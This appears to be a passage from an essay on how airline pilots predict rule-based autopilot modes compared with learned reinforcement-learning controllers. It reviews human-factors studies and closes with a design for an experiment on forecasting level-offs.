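A second mechanism is overgeneralisation. Pilots see altitude capture take over from vertical speed, level change and takeoff modes, and conclude that it takes over in any climb. But after an abandoned landing (a go-around), this 737 captures the selected altitude only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the stabiliser trim suits a single autopilot. Both conditions usually hold, but if either fails, the aircraft climbs through the altitude where the pilot expects it to stop.

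Javaux called his results preliminary. He interviewed instructors to estimate how often conditions held, and much of his evidence on pilots' beliefs came from instructors and informal observation in simulators. But the instructors confirmed some gaps he had predicted before they mentioned them, which is better support than an explanation fitted after the fact.

An Airbus case shows what can go wrong when a rule is dropped. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes A320 crews who were above the glideslope and descending steeply in vertical speed mode to get back to it. As Airbus recommended, they had already set the altitude for a possible go-around, which was above the aircraft. If they lowered the flaps too soon, the permitted speed dropped below the actual speed and a protection replaced vertical speed mode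 with an "open" mode. That mode flies towards the selected altitude, so the aircraft began to climb when the crew wanted it to descend.

This happened several times in airline service, and Airbus then offered a version that stays in vertical speed mode and reduces the rate of descent. Crow and colleagues built a small model of the autopilot with six variables and about ten rules. They compared it with the model of a pilot who has forgotten the rare transition, and a model checker found the climb.

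Crow and colleagues also treated simplification as a design question, asking how much a pilot can leave out and still be safe. Seven instructors and test pilots rated the conditions in 268 possible mode transitions on the Airbus A340 from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). The conditions that averaged above 2.5 made up what Crow and colleagues call a minimal safe mental model. To engage both autopilots, for example, a pilot should know that approach mode has to be armed or active and that the speed has to be within limits, but can safely forget that the bank has to be below 40 degrees. The experts agreed on some transitions and differed widely on others. They also relied on remembered incidents, so the method can miss a case that nobody remembers. The researchers therefore proposed checking such models by exhaustive search.

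Simplifying does not affect every part of the automation equally. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, described five surprising events to 202 airline pilots and asked what had caused them. Of the 178 pilots with usable answers, each saw three of the events:

| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the runway's radio beam after a sharp turn | 83% |
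| Aircraft ignores a new altitude during altitude capture | 49% |
| Aircraft ignores a turn command just after takeoff | 48% |
| Aircraft fails to join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| Aircraft misses the altitude limits in a programmed descent | 21% |

Mauro and colleagues point out that the overshoot is the only event a pilot could produce by hand, by turning too late at too high a speed. The others have no clear equivalent in manual flying, and the last two depend on calculations that the cockpit doesn't show. So pilots seem to already have good categories for automation that behaves as a pilot would, however it works internally.

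Pilots who thought the flight management system more predictable explained the events better, and on the programmed descent so did those who thought it more complex. Flying hours and the source of a pilot's training did not predict the answers. Cause could run either way, since a pilot who understands a system will find it predictable. The questions also asked pilots to explain events, not forecast them. Still, the finding on flying hours counts against the idea that a crew only needs more hours with a system to form the right categories.

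### Names in use

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car with driver assistance brakes hard and they can see nothing in the way. The name describes what the driver experienced, but the braking can have several causes. The camera software may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, or the map may have held a wrong speed limit, and these causes lead to different predictions for the next bridge. The car may even have braked for something real that the driver missed. The label helps drivers anticipate the braking once they add a condition, such as "under bridges in low sun", that turns out to be right.

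Major Adams called the X-15 "squirrelly" shortly before he reported a spin. The description was correct, since the aircraft was no longer holding its heading. But a pilot might use the same word for gusts, a failed damper or a badly set gain, so the engineers on the ground could not tell from the word alone which of these was the cause.

The crews who flew with learned agents in the Have Remy tests had better words for the agents' behaviour because they could borrow them from air combat. They had a familiar name for a half roll and pull, and it matched the motion. But nothing in an agent's training defined the manoeuvre, so the match did not mean the agent would fly the same way in the next encounter. The pilots had no name for the behaviour of the agent that turned left by banking right.

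Mauro and colleagues report pilots' complaints that conventional flight management systems "drop" fixes, the named points along a route. For the runway change in their questionnaire, the cause is that the computer stores an approach as a sequence that belongs to one runway. Choosing another runway can leave a gap in the plan, and the aircraft then continues on its last good heading. This doesn't happen if the pilot changes runway before a fix that both approaches share. "It sometimes drops fixes" is a poor category, but an engineer can replace it with this rule. The engineer may have no such rule for phantom braking or an evasion agent.

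### A descent that is always gentle

Suppose a learned policy is flying an airliner down from 35,000 feet and must reach 5,000 feet at a fixed point. For simplicity, the aircraft covers 5 nautical miles a minute throughout. Nearly all the simulated descents in training were at weights between 55 and 66 tonnes, and the policy has learned to start descending 100 miles before the point, whatever the weight. It glides with the engines at idle for 80 miles and uses the last 20 to correct any error in height.

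At 60 tonnes the aircraft loses 300 feet per mile, or 1,500 feet per minute, all the way down. At a typical descent speed a heavier aircraft glides at a shallower angle. Say that each extra tonne costs 3 feet per mile. After 80 miles the aircraft is then 240 feet too high for each tonne above 60, and it has four minutes to get rid of the excess, so

final rate of descent = 1,500 + 60 × (weight in tonnes − 60) feet per minute

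| Weight | Descent rate, first 80 miles | Descent rate, last 20 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 55 tonnes | 1,575 ft/min | 1,200 ft/min |
| 60 tonnes | 1,500 ft/min | 1,500 ft/min |
| 66 tonnes | 1,410 ft/min | 1,860 ft/min |
| 80 tonnes | 1,200 ft/min | 2,700 ft/min |

Crews call this descent gentle, meaning it never exceeds 2,000 feet per minute. That is true on every flight between 55 and 66 tonnes but stops being true at about 68 tonnes. No manual gives this limit, and crews have had no reason to look for it.

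One night the aircraft weighs 80 tonnes. For the first sixteen minutes it descends at 1,200 feet per minute, more gently than the pilot has ever seen, so everything she observes supports the label. Then the nose drops and the descent rate more than doubles. Based on the label and her memory of ordinary flights, she would expect the aircraft to lose about 6,000 feet in the last four minutes, but it loses 10,800.

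She could have foreseen the steep finish with a different rule. Pilots commonly allow about three miles for every thousand feet they have to lose. After 80 miles the heavy aircraft is at 15,800 feet with 10,800 feet to go, which needs about 32 miles, but it has only 20 left. The rule uses two quantities shown on her instruments, and it predicts a steep finish whether the cause is weight, a tailwind or a late start. The category "gentle" doesn't predict a steep finish in any of these cases, because it sums up the descents she has seen and leaves out what made them gentle.

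The crews may eventually notice that something changes on heavy nights, and they could then repeat the firefighters' error. If the heavy flights mostly carry freight, the rule "freight descents finish steeply" will be right nearly every time, but it will fail on a half-empty freighter and on a full passenger flight with extra fuel.

### How far to trust a label

A pilot who relies on a label saves herself some checking. If a check costs c, acting on a false label costs C, and the label is false on a fraction p of flights, relying on it pays as long as

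p × C < c

With p at 1%, relying on the label is worthwhile only if being wrong is less bad than having to make 100 checks. A sudden steepening at 15,000 feet in clear air requires little more than an explanation to the passengers. The same surprise near the ground or above other traffic may be far worse than having to make any number of checks.

She has to estimate p from flights on which the label held. After n flights without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so after 300 gentle descents she can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. Even that assumes that future flights resemble past ones, and a flight on the heavy night doesn't.

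Invented categories are therefore most useful when the behaviour changes with something the pilot can see and a wrong forecast leaves time to recover. The assembly-line game offered much the same conditions. A category misleads when the pilot can't see the condition it depends on, or has substituted something that is only correlated with that condition. People also favour positive linear relations, so a crew is more likely to notice that more weight means a steeper descent than that the descent is steepest on nights when it starts most gently.

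### Invented labels and official ones

A designer's mode name has advantages that an invented label lacks, though fewer than one might expect.

| | Invented label, such as "gentle" | Mode label, such as altitude hold |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the crew | If they have talked about it, and perhaps in different senses | Yes, in manuals and callouts |
| Displayed | No | Usually, though not always under its own name |
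| Tied to a real boundary | Sometimes, and only roughly | Yes, to a condition in the software |
| Correctable by training | Once somebody has found where it fails | Yes, where the written rules are complete |

Problems with **sharing** are the easiest for a crew to fix. Two pilots who both call the descent gentle may mean different things, one a low rate of descent and the other a smooth change of pitch, but they could find out by asking. Mauro and colleagues found that first officers attributed more of their knowledge of automation to other pilots than captains did, so pilots already have a way to pass on informal labels. Manuals at least standardise mode names. The pilots who answered the questionnaire all knew the official vocabulary, but only about one in five could explain why the programmed descent missed altitude limits.

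The **display** supports mode names less than it should. On the 737 that Javaux studied, level change mode never appears on the annunciator by name. In a climb, the crew sees "N1" for the engines and "MCP SPD" for the pitch, and has to work out the mode from the pair. When the aircraft levels off at an intermediate altitude during a programmed climb or descent, the pitch annunciation changes to "ALT HOLD", although the programmed vertical mode is still engaged. Only the thrust annunciation beside it indicates this, so a pilot who relies on the pitch label gets the mode wrong. For a few modes, then, the crew of a conventional aircraft has to infer the state from indirect signs, much as the crew of an aircraft flown by a learned policy always does.

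Official labels are plainly better at marking the boundary of a behaviour. On the same 737, the autopilot goes to vertical speed mode if the pilot changes the selected altitude by more than 100 feet during capture. Few pilots may remember that figure, but an instructor can look it up. Nobody chose the 68-tonne figure, which is the weight at which the policy's behaviour crosses the crew's limit. An engineer who heard crews call the descent gentle could define "gentle" in numbers, fly the policy in a simulator at weights from 50 to 90 tonnes, and tell the crews at which weights the description stops being true. That would be the learned policy's version of a minimal safe mental model. However, the A340 experts had a list of transitions to rate, while this engineer has to start from the crews' own words, and crews will have no word for a behaviour they have never seen.

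**Correction by training** requires a correct account to teach, and even for modes that can be hard to get. Javaux found the 737's operations manual sometimes incomplete, incoherent or wrong, and he needed a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions to finish his list. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. An instructor could cover the first three for the learned descent in a few minutes, but the fourth would require a set of simulator runs, including some with a heavy aircraft.

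Pilots may also keep using a label that has worked well for them. In *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000) let people learn to rely on a fairly accurate but imperfect clue, then showed them a diagram of a more complicated relation that would have allowed perfect performance. The paper's subtitle refers to "expediency and resistance to knowledge restructuring". A crew that has flown 300 gentle descents has a similar clue, fairly accurate but imperfect.

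Software updates make the difference larger. When Airbus changed the A320's speed protection, it could describe the change in a sentence, and an instructor could tell pilots which old expectation to discard. If engineers retrain the descent policy on more data, the weight at which its descents stop being gentle may move from 68 tonnes up to 75, or down to 62, a weight the crews fly every week. The crews would first learn that their word no longer applied when the aircraft descended steeply.

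## Experiments on how well people predict each kind of controller

An engineer can use a simulator to find the weight at which a descent stops being gentle, but measuring how well pilots predict that descent takes an experiment with people. The experimenter shows participants the machine at work, stops it, and asks what it will do next. Most of these experiments have used simple agents in grid worlds on a computer screen. The tasks differ between experiments, so a higher score for one kind of agent doesn't show that people find it easier to anticipate.

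### Agents that follow written rules

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, wrote ten programs that each move an agent around a grid. At every step the agent can stay put, move in one of four directions, or pick up or drop a coloured block. One program walks left until it hits a wall, then right until it hits the opposite wall. Another carries a green block towards an empty corner. All ten are finite state machines, which have a short list of internal states and rules for moving between them, much like an autopilot's modes. The screen never shows the states, so an onlooker is like a pilot without a mode display.

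Jha and colleagues showed participants three runs of an agent, then 20 steps of another run, and asked them to predict its next five actions. They don't state the participants' accuracy in the text, but they compare it with that of their own software, ROTE. ROTE uses a language model to write candidate programs that could have produced the steps so far, and weights each program by how well it fits. Over several steps, ROTE's best version predicted about 52% of the scripted agents' actions, against about 17% for blind guessing among six actions. It did not do significantly worse than people (p = 0.31 for one step, p = 0.17 for several), so people were probably right at least half the time, although the tests could have missed a real difference.

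Accuracy depends heavily on how far ahead people predict, even for rules this simple. Suppose the left-right agent takes nine moves to cross a corridor. Someone who has missed the rule and expects the agent to keep going the same way will predict the next move correctly 8 times in 9, but the fifth move ahead only 4 times in 9.

Some of the agents also behave alike until conditions change. One program follows the wall clockwise. Another also circles the grid, but tries to avoid touching coloured blocks and leaves the wall to get round them. An observer who has seen the second agent only where there are no blocks could easily mistake it for the first, and would then mispredict its path at the next block.

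Jha and colleagues build on earlier research suggesting that people often treat others as following a script, such as "wait for the green light, then go", without working out their beliefs and goals. ROTE's results fit that idea, and its shorter programs tended to predict better. But when 25 people forecast the moves of human players acting out the ten scripts, they predicted moves in goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, much better than ROTE did, while ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns. So people seem to use goals as well as scripts. Jha and colleagues say that further tests are needed to show whether ROTE's programs match how people reason. These results give only indirect support for the premise that people anticipate machines using a compact description.

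### Forecasting from a goal

A learned policy has no list of states, but its training reward gives it something like a goal, which can also describe its behavior compactly. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people to predict two simulated robots. One was a taxi that delivers a package on a grid of twelve squares. It loses a point for each action and extra points for mud, and regains some at recharging stations. The other robot had to reach a destination and could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each move. Participants watched demonstrations, drew the path they expected in new layouts, and saw the correct path when they were wrong.

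To predict behavior from a goal, an observer has to work out the trade-offs. Suppose the taxi goes two squares out of its way to avoid one patch of mud, but drives through another patch when the detour would take four. Its extra penalty for a patch of mud must be between two and four points. The observer can then predict its choice in any layout with one patch and a detour of two or four squares. She can't predict its choice when there are two patches in the way and the detour is six squares, because the total mud penalty could be anywhere between four and eight points.

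Some participants only drew the path, some also explained their reasoning, and some first had to correct a wrong path. The teaching method made no significant difference straight after the lesson or in a second test 24 to 36 hours later, which 30 people took. The groups of 12 to 14 were too small to detect a modest effect, and Narayan estimates that at least 20 people per group were needed. The choice of robot did matter, as people predicted the skateboard robot much less well straight after the lesson. Narayan attributes this to closer trade-offs between that robot's costs.

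Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs, and those 15 generally outperformed the others. This kind of reasoning may improve performance, or more capable participants may tend to reason that way.

Both robots followed the best possible policy for their reward, so the goal described their behavior exactly. A neural network trained on the same reward would follow it less closely. The two crosswind networks had the same goal but behaved differently, so a pilot who predicted their behavior from that goal would be wrong about one of them.

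### Forecasting learned agents from examples

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested how well people predict a learned policy's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. People watched examples of the policy moving through a small set of rooms, starting in the top-left room. In one task, they then picked out the behaviour it would show when starting in the top-right room. In the other, they said whether it would reach its goal from there.

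| How the researchers chose the examples | Picked the right behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical situations | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual situations, off the policy's usual path | 36% | 69% |

With 10 people per row in the first task and about 20 in the second, the figures are rough. Even so, 4% is strikingly low, since random guessing would do better on any question with fewer than 25 options. People who had seen random examples may have chosen behaviour that looked familiar. The predictions of success are hard to interpret without the policy's own success rate, because someone who always answered "success" for a policy that succeeds 63% of the time would score 63%. The choice of examples seems to have greatly affected how well people could predict, which is a reason to show pilots unusual conditions in training.

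Experiments with continuous actions are rarer. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of training. A cleaning robot moved between squares, choosing its actions from a table of learned scores. A robot arm pushed a box of medicine across a tabletop, using a neural network that could command a movement of any size. After each video, people estimated how much the robot had learned and described its goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning.

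Participants did not have to predict the robot's next movement, so the study gives no forecast accuracy for either robot. It does show what people would base a forecast on. In a preliminary study, nine people watched an agent cross a grid of ice and holes. One inferred that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", though its reward did not include safety. Someone who believed this would expect the agent to keep well away from every hole, and would be wrong wherever the learned route ran along the edge of one.

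### What a short description adds

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, measured how much better people predict an agent's behaviour after reading a description of it. The 29 participants, all university students, watched an animated search-and-rescue mission in a 20-room building, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They predicted the agent's next move without knowing anything about its strategy, then read an explanation and predicted again.

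There were four kinds of explanation. For "Path" explanations, software fitted a decision tree to the agent's behaviour and extracted the few rules that led to the current action, and a language model put those rules into prose. "Template" explanations listed the tree's rules as plain text. "State" explanations came from a language model that was given only samples of the agent's behaviour. A human expert wrote the fourth kind.

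People made clearly better forecasts with Path explanations than without help, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the main text gives an odds ratio of 4 and the appendix gives 14. If people were right 40% of the time without help, they would be right 73% or 90% of the time with Path explanations, depending on the ratio. Path also beat State and Template, and did not differ significantly from the expert.

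The baseline is probably better evidence about rule-based agents than about learned ones. Zhang and colleagues used hand-written strategies in this environment for their other tests so that they would know the true reason for each action, and the participants' cases seem to come from the same strategies. One strategy searches every room before clearing any rubble, and another clears rubble as soon as it appears. Sometimes the two strategies choose the same current action but different next actions, so a person who has only watched the agent can't tell which one it is following. This is the same hidden-mode problem, and a sentence naming the strategy solves it.

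The result supports the argument for keeping modes, since people predict behaviour better with a short account of the rule than from watching alone. But Path needs only observations of behaviour, so engineers could also apply it to a learned policy. The account would then be only as accurate as the tree's fit to the policy, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the method suits fine-grained control such as a series of velocity commands.

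### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares how well people predict a rule-based controller and a learned controller doing the same task. No such comparison turned up in preprints on aviation, driving or robotics either, though human-factors journals may contain one.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes close to testing this. Its 15 participants received three controllers for balancing a pole on a cart, written as a decision tree, a list of rules and a very small neural network. They traced through each one to find what it would do in five situations. This tests whether people can follow a printed program with no time pressure, as an engineer might, whereas a pilot has to forecast from the instruments and from memory.

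The most direct comparisons of rule-based and learned agents use the card game Hanabi, in which players cooperate to stack cards in order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The study was designed to develop rating scales for how cooperative a partner seems, and it did not test how well people predicted their partners' moves. The learned agent had trained by playing with the rule-based one, so the two may be more alike than a typical learned agent and rule-based agent.

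### Why ratings are not forecasts

According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people regard rule-based Hanabi agents as better teammates, although learned agents play slightly better. People may prefer the rule-based agents because they are easier to predict, but the preference could also come from the agents' familiar conventions or from how rarely they do something that looks foolish.

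Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, collected ratings of preference, trust and predictability from 241 people who played with rule-based and learned agents. The team's final score only weakly predicted which agents people liked. Measures such as the variety of an agent's actions were better predictors. The predictability rating records only how predictable an agent seemed. The researchers did not check it against players' forecasts, and a player could call an agent predictable without ever trying to guess its next move.

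People's ratings of a machine don't reflect errors they haven't noticed. The pilots who left out the autothrottle step in Sarter and Woods's simulator would presumably have called the system predictable until the debriefing. People can also trust a machine because it is forgiving. If a learned autopilot always levels off smoothly, passengers and crew may trust it completely without being able to say, to within a thousand feet, where it will start to level off.

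In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of explanations did not reliably match how well the explanations helped them predict. Participants made far more accurate predictions with Path explanations than with State explanations, but did not significantly prefer Path in 81 direct comparisons. They clearly preferred the human expert's explanations to Path explanations, but did not predict significantly better with them. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that a State explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been right for some other strategy. These were ratings of explanations, so the result applies to ratings of controllers only by analogy. Still, a designer who had chosen between State and Path by asking people which was more helpful would have missed most of the difference in prediction accuracy.

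### What a fair comparison needs

Experiments first need to compare controllers that perform equally well, because a controller that flies badly is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to modes. Such pairs exist. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a simulated highway drive on which a tree of four simple linear rules scored 911 and a neural network with over 71,000 parameters scored 897. But the controllers also have to perform equally well under the conditions of the test. In Siu and colleagues' trials, the rule-based SmartBot and a learned agent called OBL2 averaged 23.3 and 23.4 points out of 25 when each played with a copy of itself, but 10.4 and 14.8 when they played with a mixed pool of other agents.

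**Equal exposure** means the same number of hours and examples with each controller. Jha and colleagues gave their human participants three more runs than ROTE was given. They justify this by arguing that the language models' training had already included many grid worlds, but that reason would not apply to a comparison between two groups of pilots. Both groups should also get the same amount of teaching time and the best material available for their controller.

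Test questions also need to be chosen so that people can't score well by always giving the most common answer. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) had 147 people predict an agent's actions in situations that weren't in the summary they had seen. It used situations in which each action was the right answer equally often. In flight, the most common answer is that the automation will carry on as it is, so a test made up of routine moments would overstate how well people predict it.

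Forecasts also need testing over several time spans. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) describes robot plans designed so that an observer who has seen the first few actions can work out the rest. In its experiment, people steered their own small robot and had to adapt to the other robot's moves, so a wrong forecast affected what they did next.

Finally, the participants should be trained operators. Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who had only minutes of practice and nothing at stake beyond a small bonus.

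### A test on the level-off

Suppose an experimenter recruits airline pilots who have never flown the simulated aircraft and divides them into three groups. The first flies a conventional autopilot with its mode annunciations. The second flies the same autopilot with the annunciations blank. The third flies a policy trained by reinforcement learning to level off at the selected altitude. Including the second group lets the experimenter separate the effect of the mode names from the effect of the rules.

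Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter runs both controllers through several thousand simulated climbs and adjusts the learned policy's training until the two match on overshoot, time to level off and passenger comfort. The experimenter trains six learned policies from different random starts, since they may perform equally well but behave differently. Having a sixth of the third group fly each one would show how much the results depend on the policy.

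Every pilot gets four hours of instruction and practice, including 60 level-offs, then takes a test and repeats it a month later. During the test, the simulator freezes at 48 moments, and the pilot predicts the aircraft's altitude ten seconds, one minute and two minutes ahead, with a range she is 90% sure of. A third of the moments come from routine climbs.

Another third lie near thresholds. To find them for either controller, the experimenter runs pairs of climbs that start almost identically and picks the pairs whose paths differ most two minutes later. Many of the conventional autopilot's threshold cases will involve changing the selected altitude around the time capture begins, but nobody knows in advance where a learned policy's will be. Each group also forecasts some of the other controller's threshold cases, so that neither group faces only the hardest cases for its own controller.

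The last third have weights, winds and sensor faults that were not in the learned policy's training data. The conventional autopilot flies under the same conditions.

The experimenter would record four things:

- **Accuracy**, the share of forecasts within 100 feet at ten seconds, 200 feet at one minute and 300 feet at two minutes. A test at ten seconds alone would pass a pilot who wrongly expects the climb to continue.
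- **Skill**, equal to 1 − (the pilot's average error / the average error of assuming that the present climb rate continues). If the simple assumption is out by 600 feet on average and the pilot by 150, her skill is 0.75. It shows whether she has learned anything about the controller or is just watching an easy climb.
- **Confident errors**, the share of cases in which the true altitude falls outside her 90% range. A well-calibrated pilot would miss one in ten.
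- **Takeovers**, from a few extra runs without a freeze, some of them heading for an altitude violation. The experimenter counts how often pilots take control in time and how often they do so for no reason.

Pilots would also rate their trust in the system, so that the experimenter could check how closely the ratings follow the forecasts.

If a pilot's accuracy typically varies by 15 percentage points from one person to the next, and a difference of 10 points is the smallest worth detecting, the usual formula for an 80% chance of finding it is

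pilots per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 10)² ≈ 36

That makes 108 pilots, about five times as many as in either simulator study of mode awareness on the Boeing 737 and 747. With 36 pilots in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7 points. The experimenter could therefore claim that two groups are equally accurate, to within 10 points, only if their scores differed by no more than about 3 points.

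| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The learned-policy group forecasts at least as accurately in all three kinds of case | Removing modes |
| The groups tie in routine climbs, but both autopilot groups make more confident errors near thresholds | Removing modes, at least inside the training data |
| The groups tie in routine climbs, but the learned-policy group does much worse beyond the training data | Keeping modes, or stopping the learned policy at a known limit |
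| The group with annunciations beats both other groups, which tie | Keeping named modes, because the names do the work |
| Both autopilot groups beat the learned-policy group by a similar margin | Keeping written rules, with the display mattering less |

The fourth result would also suggest trying a learned policy with some display of what it is about to do.

Four hours of practice can't reproduce the effect of years of uneventful flying, after which a pilot stops looking for trouble, and the month's delay only partly makes up for this. Pilots who know they are in an experiment will also watch more closely than they would on a night flight. Both effects probably make rare surprises look easier to anticipate than they are, for either kind of controller. The level-off also makes prediction easier because small differences die out. The same test on an agent that dodges missiles would need forecasts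 over a few seconds, and a different controller could be easier to predict.
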